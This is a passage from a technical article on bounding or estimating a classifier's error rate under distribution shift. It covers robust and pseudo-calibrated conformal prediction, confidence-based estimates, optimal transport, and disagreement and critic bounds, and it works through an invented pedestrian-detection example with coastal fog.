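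Another approach raises the threshold until the sets have the intended coverage for every distribution in a ball around the source. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) do this in *Robust Validation* for a family of distances that includes the chi-squared distance. The worst miscoverage is then the same expression as the chi-squared bound on the error rate, with the source miscoverage a in place of the source error:

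a + √(χ² · a · (1 − a)).

On the coast, where χ² is 8.9, a has to be about 1 in 89,000 for this to be 1%. The test set has only 10,000 images, so every prediction set would have to contain both labels. In the dense-fog variant, χ² is infinite and no number of source images would be enough.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a ball of distributions that allows inputs outside the source's support. A distribution is in the ball if it can be reached by moving each source image a distance of at most ε and then replacing a fraction ρ of the images with anything. The first change could represent slightly different lighting and the second a new kind of scene. The paper shows that a ball of image distributions becomes a similar ball of score distributions, which reduces a problem with millions of pixels to one with a single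 number per image. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the result to safe planning, describes the new threshold as the ordinary one with two additions. The fraction ρ raises the threshold's quantile from 1 − α to 1 − α + ρ, and ε adds the largest change in score that a movement of that size can cause.

For 99% coverage, the share ρ of images that can change without restriction has to be below 1%, since otherwise the position given by the formula passes the end of the list. Dense fog makes up 10% of the variant, so at that coverage, with a ball that includes the variant, every image gets both labels, even the clear ones. An operator who accepts 80% coverage could allow for ρ = 10% by using the threshold for 90% coverage. Somebody has to justify the choice of ε and ρ, as with the radius of the earlier certificates.

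### Letting the classifier label the new images

An operator with unlabelled coastal images could also calibrate on them directly, using the classifier's own outputs as labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) analyses this procedure, called **pseudo-calibration**, for a shift that changes how each class looks but not how common it is. A new sensor could cause such a shift.

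The simplest version treats the top label as the true one, which makes the threshold too low because the top label always has the lowest score. With the score that Siahkali and colleagues use, the sets never contain more than one label, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. The share of sets with two labels would always be zero, and an operator who chose α = 1% would calculate an error rate of at most 1% on any route, however inaccurate the classifier is there.

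Siahkali and colleagues prove that coverage in the new conditions is at least

1 − α − R − Lδ.

R is the classifier's average loss on the source, where a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer with a narrow margin over the next label counts as a fraction of 1. L limits how quickly the margin can change as the image changes, and δ is the average distance that the images of each class have moved. R can be measured on the test set, but δ can't be measured without target labels, because it compares images of the same class.

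The improved version, source-tuned pseudo-calibration, keeps the classifier's label when its confidence is fairly high and uses a random label otherwise. Random labels tend to have high scores, so they raise the threshold. The cut-off between the two cases is the highest value that still gives the intended coverage on labelled source images.

The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), with added noise and random changes in contrast, brightness and position. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, without artificial changes. The intended coverage was 80%.

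| Images | Coverage, source labels | Coverage, classifier's own labels | Coverage, source-tuned | Labels per set, source-tuned | Labels per set, true target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild shift | 72.1% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, strong shift | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 2.27 | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, medium shift | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% | 3.84 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, strong shift | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% | 4.84 | 5.06 |
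| CIFAR-100, mild shift | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% | 15.23 | 5.76 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 66.2% | 62.5% | 91.8% | 2.32 | 1.35 |

Even on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 80% to 66%. The source-tuned version had much higher coverage, usually because its prediction sets were larger than necessary. On ImageNet with added noise, blur or fog, its coverage was 99% against a target of 90%. Its sets contained an average of 508 of the 1,000 labels, compared with 145 when calibrated with true labels from the corrupted images. Under the strongest shift on MNIST, its coverage was 52.5%, well below the target, and no one could have detected this from the unlabelled images.

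Siahkali and colleagues explain why with an exact formula. Coverage of the true labels equals coverage of the stand-in labels, plus the share of images where the set contains the top label but not the stand-in, minus the share where it contains the top label but not the true one. For the strong shift on MNIST, coverage of the true labels is 79.9 + 20.1 − 47.5 = 52.5%. The operator can calculate the first two terms without target labels, but needs them to calculate the third, which is the term that grew.

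The guaranteed coverage is also far below the coverage the method achieves. For the mild shift on CIFAR-100, the guarantee was 16.7% for the simple version and 36.3% for the source-tuned version, which covered about 93%. Even those guarantees used target labels to calculate the classifier's loss. The experiments support using source-tuned pseudo-calibration to get more cautious sets, but it cannot provide the known miscoverage that the error bound needs.

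### A few labels from the new conditions

If the operator has some labelled images from the new conditions, they can calibrate on them, and the ordinary guarantee then holds in those conditions. Average coverage can still hide a group of images on which the classifier nearly always fails, and Zhou and colleagues address this problem.

**Audited conformal prediction** splits the labelled target images in two. The first part trains an audit model, a second classifier that predicts whether the original one is right about a given image. Its input can be the image, the original classifier's confidence or the distance to the training data. The second part calibrates the prediction sets. One version uses the audit model to correct the original classifier's probabilities before calibrating. Two others group the images by predicted reliability and calibrate each group separately, one with two groups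 and the other with more.

The separate calibration protects the truly unreliable images only if the audit model finds them. Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage in such a group is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) · (share of images put in the wrong group) / (share of images in the group).

If α is 10%, a tenth of the images are unreliable, and the audit model misplaces 2% of all images, the guaranteed coverage for the unreliable images is 90% − 22% = 68%.

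In the main experiment on real images, a classifier learned to recognise tumours in tissue slides from one hospital. The target data contained 90% slides from that hospital and 10% from another, and 500 of the target slides had labels. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90.1% coverage overall, but only 19.7% on slides where the classifier was right for at most a third of similar slides. The audited versions reached between 71% and 84% coverage on that group. Their prediction sets contained 1.04 to 1.09 labels on average, compared with 1.04 for the ordinary method.

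Retraining the classifier on the same labels did even better on the least reliable slides, at 88.8%, but produced sets averaging 1.25 labels. With 2,000 labelled slides, the audited versions reached 86% to 90% in that group and the retrained classifier reached 91%. Auditing's main benefit is therefore that it protects the hard cases without adding extra labels to the easy ones.

On CIFAR-10, with contrast drastically reduced in a tenth of the images, coverage for the least reliable group rose from 44% to between 67% and 86%. The prediction sets also grew more here, averaging 3.7 labels in the version that reached 86%, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary method.

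An operator who has labelled 500 coastal images can bound the overall error rate at about 11% just by counting the errors. The audit model helps to find the images where those errors occur.

### Labels that arrive later

Some labels come for free after a delay. If a component predicts where the vehicle ahead will be in two seconds, the car can measure the true position two seconds later. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback to adjust the sets as conditions change. Let mₜ be 1 if the set at time t left out the true value and 0 if not. After each prediction, the method updates the miscoverage level it uses for the next one:

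αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ).

With α = 1% and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the next prediction set larger. Each success raises the level by 0.005 percentage points.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the shift. If the level αₜ falls to zero or below, the prediction set contains everything and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it reaches 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Summing the updates over T predictions shows that the actual share of misses differs from α by exactly the absolute difference between the final and initial levels, divided by γT. This is at most (1 + 2γ)/(γT), or 202/T when γ = 0.005.

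This guarantee covers only the long-run average. Prediction sets that include every label 99% of the time and are empty the rest of the time would satisfy it. At ten predictions a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 predictions, and the miss rate is within 0.6 percentage points of 1%. A minute in a fog bank produces only 600, and the bound allows up to 35% of those sets to miss. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets change size abruptly after every miss. A more basic problem for the pedestrian classifier is that the method gets no feedback if the car never detects the pedestrian.

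## Estimating error from the model's own confidence

Most classifiers output a probability with each label, such as 97% for "no pedestrian". The probability of the chosen label is the classifier's confidence. If confidence matches accuracy at every level, so that the classifier is right on 97% of the images that get a confidence of 97%, an operator could estimate the error rate on the coast by averaging the confidence over the unlabelled images and subtracting the result from 100%.

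### What calibration would give

A classifier is calibrated on a distribution if its confidence matches how often it is right there:

P[f(x) = y | conf(x) = p] = p, for every confidence p.

Averaging both sides over the target images gives the accuracy on the left and the average confidence on the right, so

err(T) = 1 − E_T[conf(x)].

Calculating the right-hand side requires no labels. But the equation depends on the model being calibrated in the target conditions, and checking that does require labels, because it means counting how many of the coastal images with a confidence of 97% the model classified correctly.

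Calibration on the test set does not ensure calibration elsewhere, even if only the mix of weather changes. In the conformal example, the classifier was wrong on 99 of the 9,680 test images with a confidence above 80%, or 1.0%. If it behaves the same way within each type of weather, it is wrong on 255 of the 4,300 such images from the coast, or 5.9%, because fog is more common there and the classifier is wrong at high confidence more often in fog.

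Calibration also doesn't make a classifier useful. One that outputs "no pedestrian, 90%" for every image is calibrated wherever 10% of the images show a pedestrian. Outside the school at closing time, where 30% of the images show one, its error rate would be 30%, but its confidence would still imply 10%.

### Where the probabilities come from

A network computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between the scores. Networks often produce differences that are too large, which makes them overconfident. **Temperature scaling** corrects this by dividing every z by one number, the temperature, chosen to fit labelled source images. A temperature of 2 reduces a confidence of 98% to 88% without changing the predicted label.

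An **ensemble** averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar images, which lowers the average confidence. Bayesian methods treat a network's weights as uncertain and average its predictions over many plausible values of the weights. Exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so engineers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the weights, and Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with different random parts switched off.

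*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and on text and advertising data. Every method's calibration got worse as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but fell behind ensembles and dropout under strong distortion. On the advertising data, its probabilities were worse than the uncorrected ones. Ensembles did best in most tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong distortion, so the extra size of an ensemble does not explain its advantage.

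For more recent models, how closely average confidence tracks accuracy depends on the model and the type of distortion. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested several models, including two versions of CLIP that classified images without training on the task. They measured how well a straight line relates average confidence to accuracy across 95 distorted versions of the ImageNet test set. The fit (R²) was 0.93 and 0.96 for the CLIP models and 0.97 for a vision transformer, but only 0.54 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. With a different set of distortions, which account for scene depth and include fog, ConvNeXt reached 0.97.

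A good fit does not establish calibration, since R² could be close to 1 even if confidence were 20 points too high on every set. For most of these models, confidence falls when accuracy falls, but an operator would need labelled examples of similar shifts to learn how much confidence falls for a given drop in accuracy.

### From confidence to an error rate

Suppose the invented classifier has an average confidence of 98.8% on the test set and 95.0% on the coastal route. The **average confidence** method then estimates an error rate of 5.0% on the coastal route. For the test set it estimates 1.2%, but the classifier was wrong on 2.0% of those images. The coastal estimate is therefore probably too low as well.

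Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) propose **difference of confidences** in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. The method adds the fall in average confidence to the measured test error. This gives 2.0% + 3.8% = 5.8%, which is right if the classifier is overconfident by the same amount on the test set and in the new conditions. They also fit a regression on labelled, artificially distorted images to learn how far accuracy falls for each point of confidence lost. If that ratio were 1.6, the estimate would be 2.0% + 1.6 × 3.8%, or 8.1%.

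**Average thresholded confidence**, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, only counts images:

1. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source images with a confidence below t equals the error rate on the source.
2. Use the share of target images below t as the estimate of the target error rate.

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 test images fall below a confidence threshold of 70%, the same number that the classifier got wrong. On the coast, 350 of the 5,000 images fall below that threshold, so the estimated error rate there is 7.0%.

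The images below the threshold don't have to be the ones that the classifier gets wrong. The share of images below t consists of right and wrong answers, and the error rate consists of wrong answers below and above t. Subtracting one from the other gives

estimate − err(T) = P_T[below t and right] − P_T[above t and wrong].

The choice of t makes the two terms equal on the test set. If 80 of the 200 low-confidence answers there are wrong, 120 right answers fall below the threshold and 120 wrong ones fall above it. The coastal estimate is correct only if the two terms are also equal on the coast. Suppose the coastal error rate is 8.6%, as reweighting by weather suggests, so that 430 answers are wrong, 125 of them below the threshold. Then 225 low-confidence answers are right and 305 high-confidence answers are wrong, so the estimate of 350 errors is 80 too low. Without labels, the operator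 can see that 350 answers have low confidence but not how many of them are wrong.

The method also works with entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. With two classes, entropy ranks images in the same order as confidence, so the estimate for the pedestrian classifier would be identical. Temperature scaling doesn't change this order, but it can change the estimate when there are more classes.

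### How close the estimates came

Guillory and colleagues estimated the accuracy of a dozen types of network trained on ImageNet in new conditions, including recollected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Assuming that accuracy stayed the same gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence as the estimate reduced the error to 9.2 points, the difference of confidences reduced it to 7.2, and the regression version reduced it to 5.0.

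Their results also show that testing such methods only on artificial shifts can be misleading. The Fréchet distance compares the distributions of a network's internal features. It and the regression version were both off by 3.9 points when predicting accuracy on new artificial distortions, but on the natural shifts the Fréchet distance did worse than average confidence. The regression version was less accurate than average confidence for two kinds of artificial blur, which could matter for a lens covered in dew.

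Average thresholded confidence was tested on a wider range of data, covering photographs, handwritten digits, satellite and microscope images, product reviews and online comments. Some tests used new subpopulations, in which the classes stay the same but include kinds of object missing from the training data. For the pedestrian classifier, an equivalent test would use images of people in wheelchairs when the training data had none. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points for some of the tests, with temperature scaling and with entropy as the score for the thresholded method.

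| New conditions | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Microscope images of cells | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
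| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

The paper claims estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This roughly holds for many of the image sets, but the gain was small for cells and reviews. Thresholded confidence had the lowest error on every set with new subpopulations, but its estimates there were still off by an average of 6.6 to 18.3 points. These averages ignore the direction of the error, so they do not show how often an estimate was too low.

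The paper also analyses a simple model with one feature that determines the label and another that is only correlated with the label. The method's estimate is exact if only the second feature's correlation with the label changes. If the first feature's range shrinks, so that more examples lie near the boundary between the classes, the method overestimates accuracy. Fog may have a similar effect by reducing the contrast between a person and the background.

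### Using the whole table of predictions

Average confidence cannot reveal that a classifier has almost stopped outputting "pedestrian". Deng and colleagues therefore also measure **dispersity**, how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. They arrange the probabilities in a matrix P with one row per image and one column per class, and combine confidence and dispersity in a single score,

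‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) · n),

where n is the number of images, k the number of classes, and ‖P‖* the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when every prediction is certain and each class gets the same number of images.

Averaged over all of Deng and colleagues' tests of fixed models, the nuclear norm had an R² of 0.98 with accuracy, compared with 0.89 for thresholded confidence and 0.86 for average confidence. To turn a nuclear norm into an error rate, the operator still has to fit a line on labelled data from other shifts. Deng and colleagues fitted theirs on artificially distorted data and found that several real test sets lay close to the line.

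The nuclear norm can mislead when one class is much rarer than another. For a two-class classifier that gives every answer full confidence and outputs "pedestrian" for a fraction a of the images, the score is (√a + √(1 − a))/√2. In the label-shift example, a is 9.8% on the test set, which gives a score of 0.89. In the fog that hides more than half of the pedestrians, a falls to 5.4% and the score falls to 0.85, which is a useful warning. But outside the school, a rises to 27.4% and the score rises to 0.97, even though the error rate has doubled from 2.0% to 4.0%. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, scores of this kind became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most frequent one. Pedestrians in the invented test set are well below that level, at about 0.11 times as common as the other class. Average confidence was much less affected by the imbalance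 in those experiments.

**Optimal transport** replaces the assumption of evenly spread classes with known class frequencies. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, pair each prediction with a label from a fixed supply that has the same class proportions as the training data. The mismatch of a pair is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to that label, and the estimated error rate is the lowest possible average mismatch. With an unlimited supply of each label, every prediction would be paired with its own top label, which would give the average-confidence estimate, so fixing the supply can raise the estimate but never lower it.

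With two classes, optimal transport gives the "pedestrian" labels to the images with the highest probability of a pedestrian. In the fog example, pedestrians appear in 10% of images, but the classifier outputs "pedestrian" on only 5.4%. If it is certain of every answer, average confidence implies no errors. Optimal transport has to give "pedestrian" labels to another 4.6% of the images, each of which counts as an error, so it estimates an error rate of 4.6%. The true rate is 6.4%. The estimate is lower because each false alarm uses up a label that could have gone to an image with a missed pedestrian.

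At the school, class frequencies do change. The classifier outputs "pedestrian" on 27.4% of images, but the supply still covers only 10%, so the estimate is 17.4%, over four times the true error rate of 4.0%. Black-box shift estimation, by contrast, works at the school but fails in the fog. Neither method is safe on a foggy coast, where both the number of pedestrians and their appearance can change.

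Zang and colleagues tested their method on radar recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, made over three days in 2022. The targets were buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated object, and the background changed with the waves. They trained each detector on one of eight recordings, chosen from 71 hourly recordings, and estimated its error rate on the other 70. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points, weighting each range of true error rates equally.

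| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Thresholded confidence (entropy) | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The last method counts the pairings whose cost exceeds a threshold set on labelled source data, so a few extreme costs can't dominate the average. The confidence methods did worst on recordings with high true error rates, which they seriously underestimated. Equal weighting gives these recordings more weight than an ordinary average would.

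The large improvement depends on stable class frequencies. Zang and colleagues assume that these hardly vary between training and use, which is plausible for one radar monitoring the same stretch of water but less so for a car that moves to another town. They also prove that, if the assumption holds, the basic transport estimate is at least half the gap between the predicted and true class frequencies. This keeps the estimate from falling close to zero when that gap is large, but it does not put an upper limit on the true error rate.

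### Confident mistakes

All the confidence methods fail if the classifier is confidently wrong on a new kind of input. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) gives examples of a deep network misclassifying images with high confidence because the images showed ages, breeds or species absent from its training data. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of their digit classifiers gave high confidence to images that were not digits.

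High confidence means that an image lies far from the boundary between the classes, but the image may still be unlike anything in the training data. A picture of dense fog contains no upright shape, so a network may classify it as "no pedestrian" as confidently as it would a picture of an empty road.

ImageNet-A is an extreme test because it consists of natural photographs that people chose because a classifier got them wrong. Guillory and colleagues found that accuracy on it was 87 percentage points lower than on the ordinary test set. Estimates of accuracy based on average confidence were off by 48 points, and those from the regression version of their own method were off by 39. Fitting the regression on natural shifts instead of artificial ones reduced its error to 29 points.

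Suppose again that the classifier is sure that all 500 dense-fog images in the variant show no pedestrian, with a confidence of 99.9%. Every estimate then falls, as the error bound from the prediction sets did:

| Method (invented data) | Coastal route | Dense-fog variant |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Difference of confidences | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Thresholded confidence | 7.0% | 6.3% |
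| Error rate if light fog is as in the test set | 8.6% | 7.7% to 17.7% |

None of these estimates is a bound on the error rate. An operator can calculate a 95% upper limit of about 7.6% for the share of coastal images below the confidence threshold, but that is not a limit on errors, and it is lower than the 8.6% from reweighting. An operator cannot tell from unlabelled images alone whether confidence and errors are related in the same way on the coast as in the test set. Rosenfeld and Garg found that estimates of this kind often fell below the true error rate.

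The operator can detect the problem by labeling a few confident predictions. Suppose the operator labels 100 random coastal images on which the model's confidence is above 80%. The chance of finding four or more mistakes would be about 2% if the error rate were 1.0%, as it is for such images in the test set, and about 85% at the coastal rate of 5.9%.

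## Bounding error from disagreement between models

A classifier can be highly confident about images it mislabels, so some methods compare its labels with those of a second model. If the two models label an image differently, at least one is wrong, and no annotator is needed to detect this.

### What a second model reveals

Suppose the operator trains the invented classifier again from a different random start. With two classes, exactly one network is wrong whenever the two disagree. Write D for the share of images on which they disagree and B for the share that both get wrong. A disagreement is one error and a shared mistake is two, so

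average error rate of the two networks = D/2 + B.

Without labels, the operator can count the images on which the networks disagree (D), but not those on which both are wrong (B). If the networks disagree on 6% of the coastal images, their average error rate is at least 3%, whatever the shift. It could be as high as 97%, because both could be wrong on every image they agree on.

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2022), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same data, changing only the randomness in training. On new images from the same distribution, the rate at which the two networks disagreed was often about equal to each network's error rate. This is the **generalization disagreement equality**. With two classes, it holds when half of each network's mistakes are on images that the other network also gets wrong.

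They also prove that the error rate equals the disagreement rate on average if the training runs are calibrated as a group. Let p be the share of all possible training runs that output "pedestrian" for an image. Two random runs disagree on the image with probability 2p(1 − p). The runs are calibrated as a group if a fraction p of the images with any given p really show a pedestrian. On those images, a random run gives a false alarm with probability p(1 − p) and a miss with the same probability, so its error rate is also 2p(1 − p).

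This calibration must hold in the new conditions, as must the calibration that the confidence-based methods rely on. Suppose 90% of runs output "no pedestrian" on each image in a group of foggy images, but only 70% of those images are free of pedestrians. Two runs disagree on 18% of the images on average, while the average run is wrong on 34%.

For the coast, a disagreement rate of 6% gives an estimated error rate of 6%, assuming the networks share half their mistakes. If the true error rate is 8.6%, as reweighting by weather suggests, they share about two thirds. In the dense-fog variant, every network may output "no pedestrian" on all 500 grey images. The networks then never disagree about those images, and the estimate falls to 5.4%.

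### Three sensors that fail independently

Estimating B requires an assumption about how mistakes overlap. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) assumes that each input has three views that are independent given the label. For a car, the views might come from a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar. Once we know whether there is a pedestrian, a mistake by one sensor must not make a mistake by another more likely. The method does not assume covariate shift or label shift.

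The idea is easiest to see with two classes. Write +1 for "pedestrian" and −1 for "no pedestrian", and suppose that sensor i has the same error rate eᵢ whether or not a pedestrian is there. The product of two sensors' outputs is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is mᵢⱼ = 1 − 2Dᵢⱼ, where Dᵢⱼ is their disagreement rate. If their errors are independent,

mᵢⱼ = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ).

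Three sensors form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. Multiplying two of the equations and dividing by the third leaves

(1 − 2e₁)² = m₁₂ m₁₃ / m₂₃.

Suppose the camera and lidar disagree on 22% of scenes, the camera and radar on 26%, and the lidar and radar on 29%. The averages are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, and the right-hand side is 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so the camera's error rate is 10%. The same calculation gives 15% for the lidar and 20% for the radar. A root of −0.8 would fit the data equally well but would mean that the camera is wrong 90% of the time, so the operator also has to assume that the sensors are right more than half the time.

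A real sensor misses pedestrians and raises false alarms at different rates, so three sensors have six unknown rates. The frequency of pedestrians is a seventh unknown. Three yes-or-no outputs have eight possible patterns, whose frequencies add to one, so they give seven equations. Two sensors would give only three equations for five unknowns. Steinhardt and Liang handle more than two classes by factorising a three-way table of averages.

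Sensors that fail together break the method. A camera and a lidar both depend on light, so fog can affect both. Suppose the three error rates are still 10%, 15% and 20%, but the camera and lidar are both wrong on 8% of scenes, instead of the 1.5% that independence implies. They now disagree on only 9% of scenes, and the formula gives these results:

| Sensor (invented data) | True error rate | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if camera and lidar fail together |
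|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 10% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Lidar | 15% | 15% | 7.6% |
| Radar | 20% | 20% | 25.2% |

The method overestimates the accuracy of the two sensors that fail together and underestimates that of the independent one. Three sensors leave no spare equation to detect this. A fourth would provide a check, because m₁₂m₃₄ must equal m₁₃m₂₄ if the sensors' errors are independent. The operator can also apply the method separately in each type of weather, which removes the dependence caused by weather but not by other factors, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian from every sensor.

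### A critic trained to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg train the second model to disagree with the first as much as possible in the new conditions, and use the result as a stand-in for the worst plausible case. Their method doesn't need the second model to be independent of the first.

For the classifier f and any other classifier g, let dis(D) be the share of images from distribution D on which they disagree. The **disagreement discrepancy** is the amount by which they disagree more on the target than on the source:

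Δ(f, g) = dis(T) − dis(S).

The correct labelling, y*, can take the place of g. Its disagreement with f is simply f's error rate, so

err(T) = err(S) + Δ(f, y*).

This is exact, but calculating Δ(f, y*) requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a **critic**, a second classifier g that they train to agree with f on source images and disagree with it on target images. They assume that the correct labelling is no worse for f than the critic is:

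Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, g).

It follows that err(T) ≤ err(S) + dis(T) − dis(S), where dis is the rate at which f and the critic disagree. The labelled test set gives err(S), and measuring the disagreement rates requires no labels.

The last step allows for sampling error. In err(S) − dis(S), a test image counts +1 if both classifiers make the same mistake, −1 if f is right and the critic differs, and 0 otherwise. Each test image can therefore change the total by up to 2, and each target image by up to 1. Hoeffding's inequality with these ranges says that the measured sum is too low by more than t with probability at most exp(−2t²/(4/n_S + 1/n_T)). Setting this equal to α gives a margin of

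t = √((4/n_S + 1/n_T) · ln(1/α)/2).

Suppose the operator trains a critic on other images from the same two sources, then measures it on the 10,000 test images and the 5,000 coastal images. The critic disagrees with the classifier on 1% of the test images and 19% of the coastal ones. At 95% confidence, t is √(0.0006 × 2.996/2), or 3.0 percentage points, so the bound is

2.0% + 19% − 1% + 3.0% = 23%.

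Hoeffding's inequality is conservative here, and a normal approximation would reduce the margin to about 1 point. Even with the wider margin, the 23% bound is far below the 67% bound from total variation, and the calculation uses no weather records. Reweighting gives a tighter bound of 10.2%, but only if the operator knows that weather is the relevant difference.

### Why the critic has to be simple

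The bound depends heavily on which critics are available. An unrestricted critic could match the classifier's label in clear weather and reverse it in fog. It would disagree with the classifier on 5% of the test images and 70% of the coastal ones, so the discrepancy would be 65 points, the same as the total-variation distance, and the bound would be 70%.

Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the search to linear critics, which take weighted sums of the fixed, trained network's internal features or its logits (final class scores). Earlier experiments had found that linear classifiers on such features can stay accurate when conditions change, so a function close to the correct labelling may well be linear. Even if it isn't, some linear critic may still have a larger discrepancy than the correct labelling. They argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low target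 error, it is more likely that the error is low than that the correct labelling is very complicated.

The paper illustrates the gain with a drawing of circles and squares in which a straight line completely separates the source points from the target points, so Ben-David's divergence is at its maximum and gives no useful bound. But the straight lines that fit the source labels disagree with the classifier on at most about half of the target points, so the critic's bound is about 50%.

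Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the bound holds exactly when the assumption does. The assumption is still useful because engineers can discuss whether a particular critic is bad enough. Labels that arrive later can sometimes confirm it. Among shifts with at least 500 target images and no domain-adversarial training, Rosenfeld and Garg confirmed the assumption for 55.7% with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on logits. The other cases were inconclusive.

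In the dense-fog variant, the bound depends heavily on the choice between features and logits. If the features distinguish dense fog from an empty road, the critic can reverse its label on all 500 grey images without changing any label on the test set. It then disagrees on 0.9 × 19% + 10% = 27.1% of the images, and the bound rises to 31%. All the confidence methods gave lower estimates for this variant than for the original route.

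If the critic sees only the final scores, and these are the same for dense fog as for an empty road, it can't reverse the classifier's predictions on one without reversing them on the other. The bound then falls to 21%. That is still above 17.7%, the error rate if the classifier is wrong on every dense-fog image and its error rate in light fog matches the test set. But if dense fog made up 30% of the route, the bound would be 17% and the error rate could be 36%. When a network outputs only the probability of a pedestrian, a linear critic using that output can do little more than move the decision threshold, so it is safer to give the critic the network's features.

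### How the bound compared with estimates

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 sets of images, including photographs, satellite pictures and tissue slides. The shifts included artificial distortions, new hospitals, later years and new kinds of object. They set α to 1%. The table compares the critic with methods based on confidence, and its first three columns of figures exclude networks with domain-adversarial training, which the last column covers separately.

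| Method | Average gap from true error (points) | Validity rate | Average shortfall when too low (points) | Validity rate, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 | 2% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 | 2% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| Optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 | 18% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | none | 100% |
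| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 | 75% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 | 42% |

Thresholded confidence gave the closest estimates on average, but it underestimated the true error rate in 70% of cases. The critic on logits was further off, and its estimates were nearly always too high. Part of its average gap comes from small samples, since some target sets had only 68 images, and for those the sampling term alone is at least 18 points.

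The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods, which aim for a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore added a safety margin to each estimate, choosing its size on all but one of the data sets and testing it on the remaining one. With a margin meant to give 95% validity, thresholded confidence reached 94.4% and had the same average gap as the critic on logits, 15.0 points. However, the estimates that were still too low fell short by 8.8 points on average. An operator who can tolerate an occasional large underestimate loses little by using thresholded confidence, which is simpler.

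The 99% is also less conclusive than it looks, because the tests reuse the same 11 data sets with several training methods.

**Domain-adversarial training** uses unlabelled target images to train features from which a second network cannot distinguish source from target. It is meant to make the classifier more robust, but it also weakens the critic. A critic with a large discrepancy Δ could detect target images by labelling an image "target" whenever it disagrees with the classifier. On equal numbers of source and target images, this detector would be right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, which is 59% for the critic in the invented example. Training that makes such detectors fail therefore keeps the discrepancy small for every critic, even if the classifier's true error rate remains high.

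This explains why validity for the critic on logits dropped to 75%. When its bound failed, it was too low by an average of 5.3 points, compared with 10.0 for thresholded confidence. The bound from the critic on features never failed in these tests, and its average gap was 19.2 points. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this weakness before they ran the tests, because the assumption is explicit enough that they could see what would violate it.

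### Discounting the overlap

Some images are about equally typical of the source and the target. Training pushes the critic to agree with the classifier on such images when they come from the source and to disagree when they come from the target. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that this conflict makes training unstable and the critic more pessimistic than necessary.

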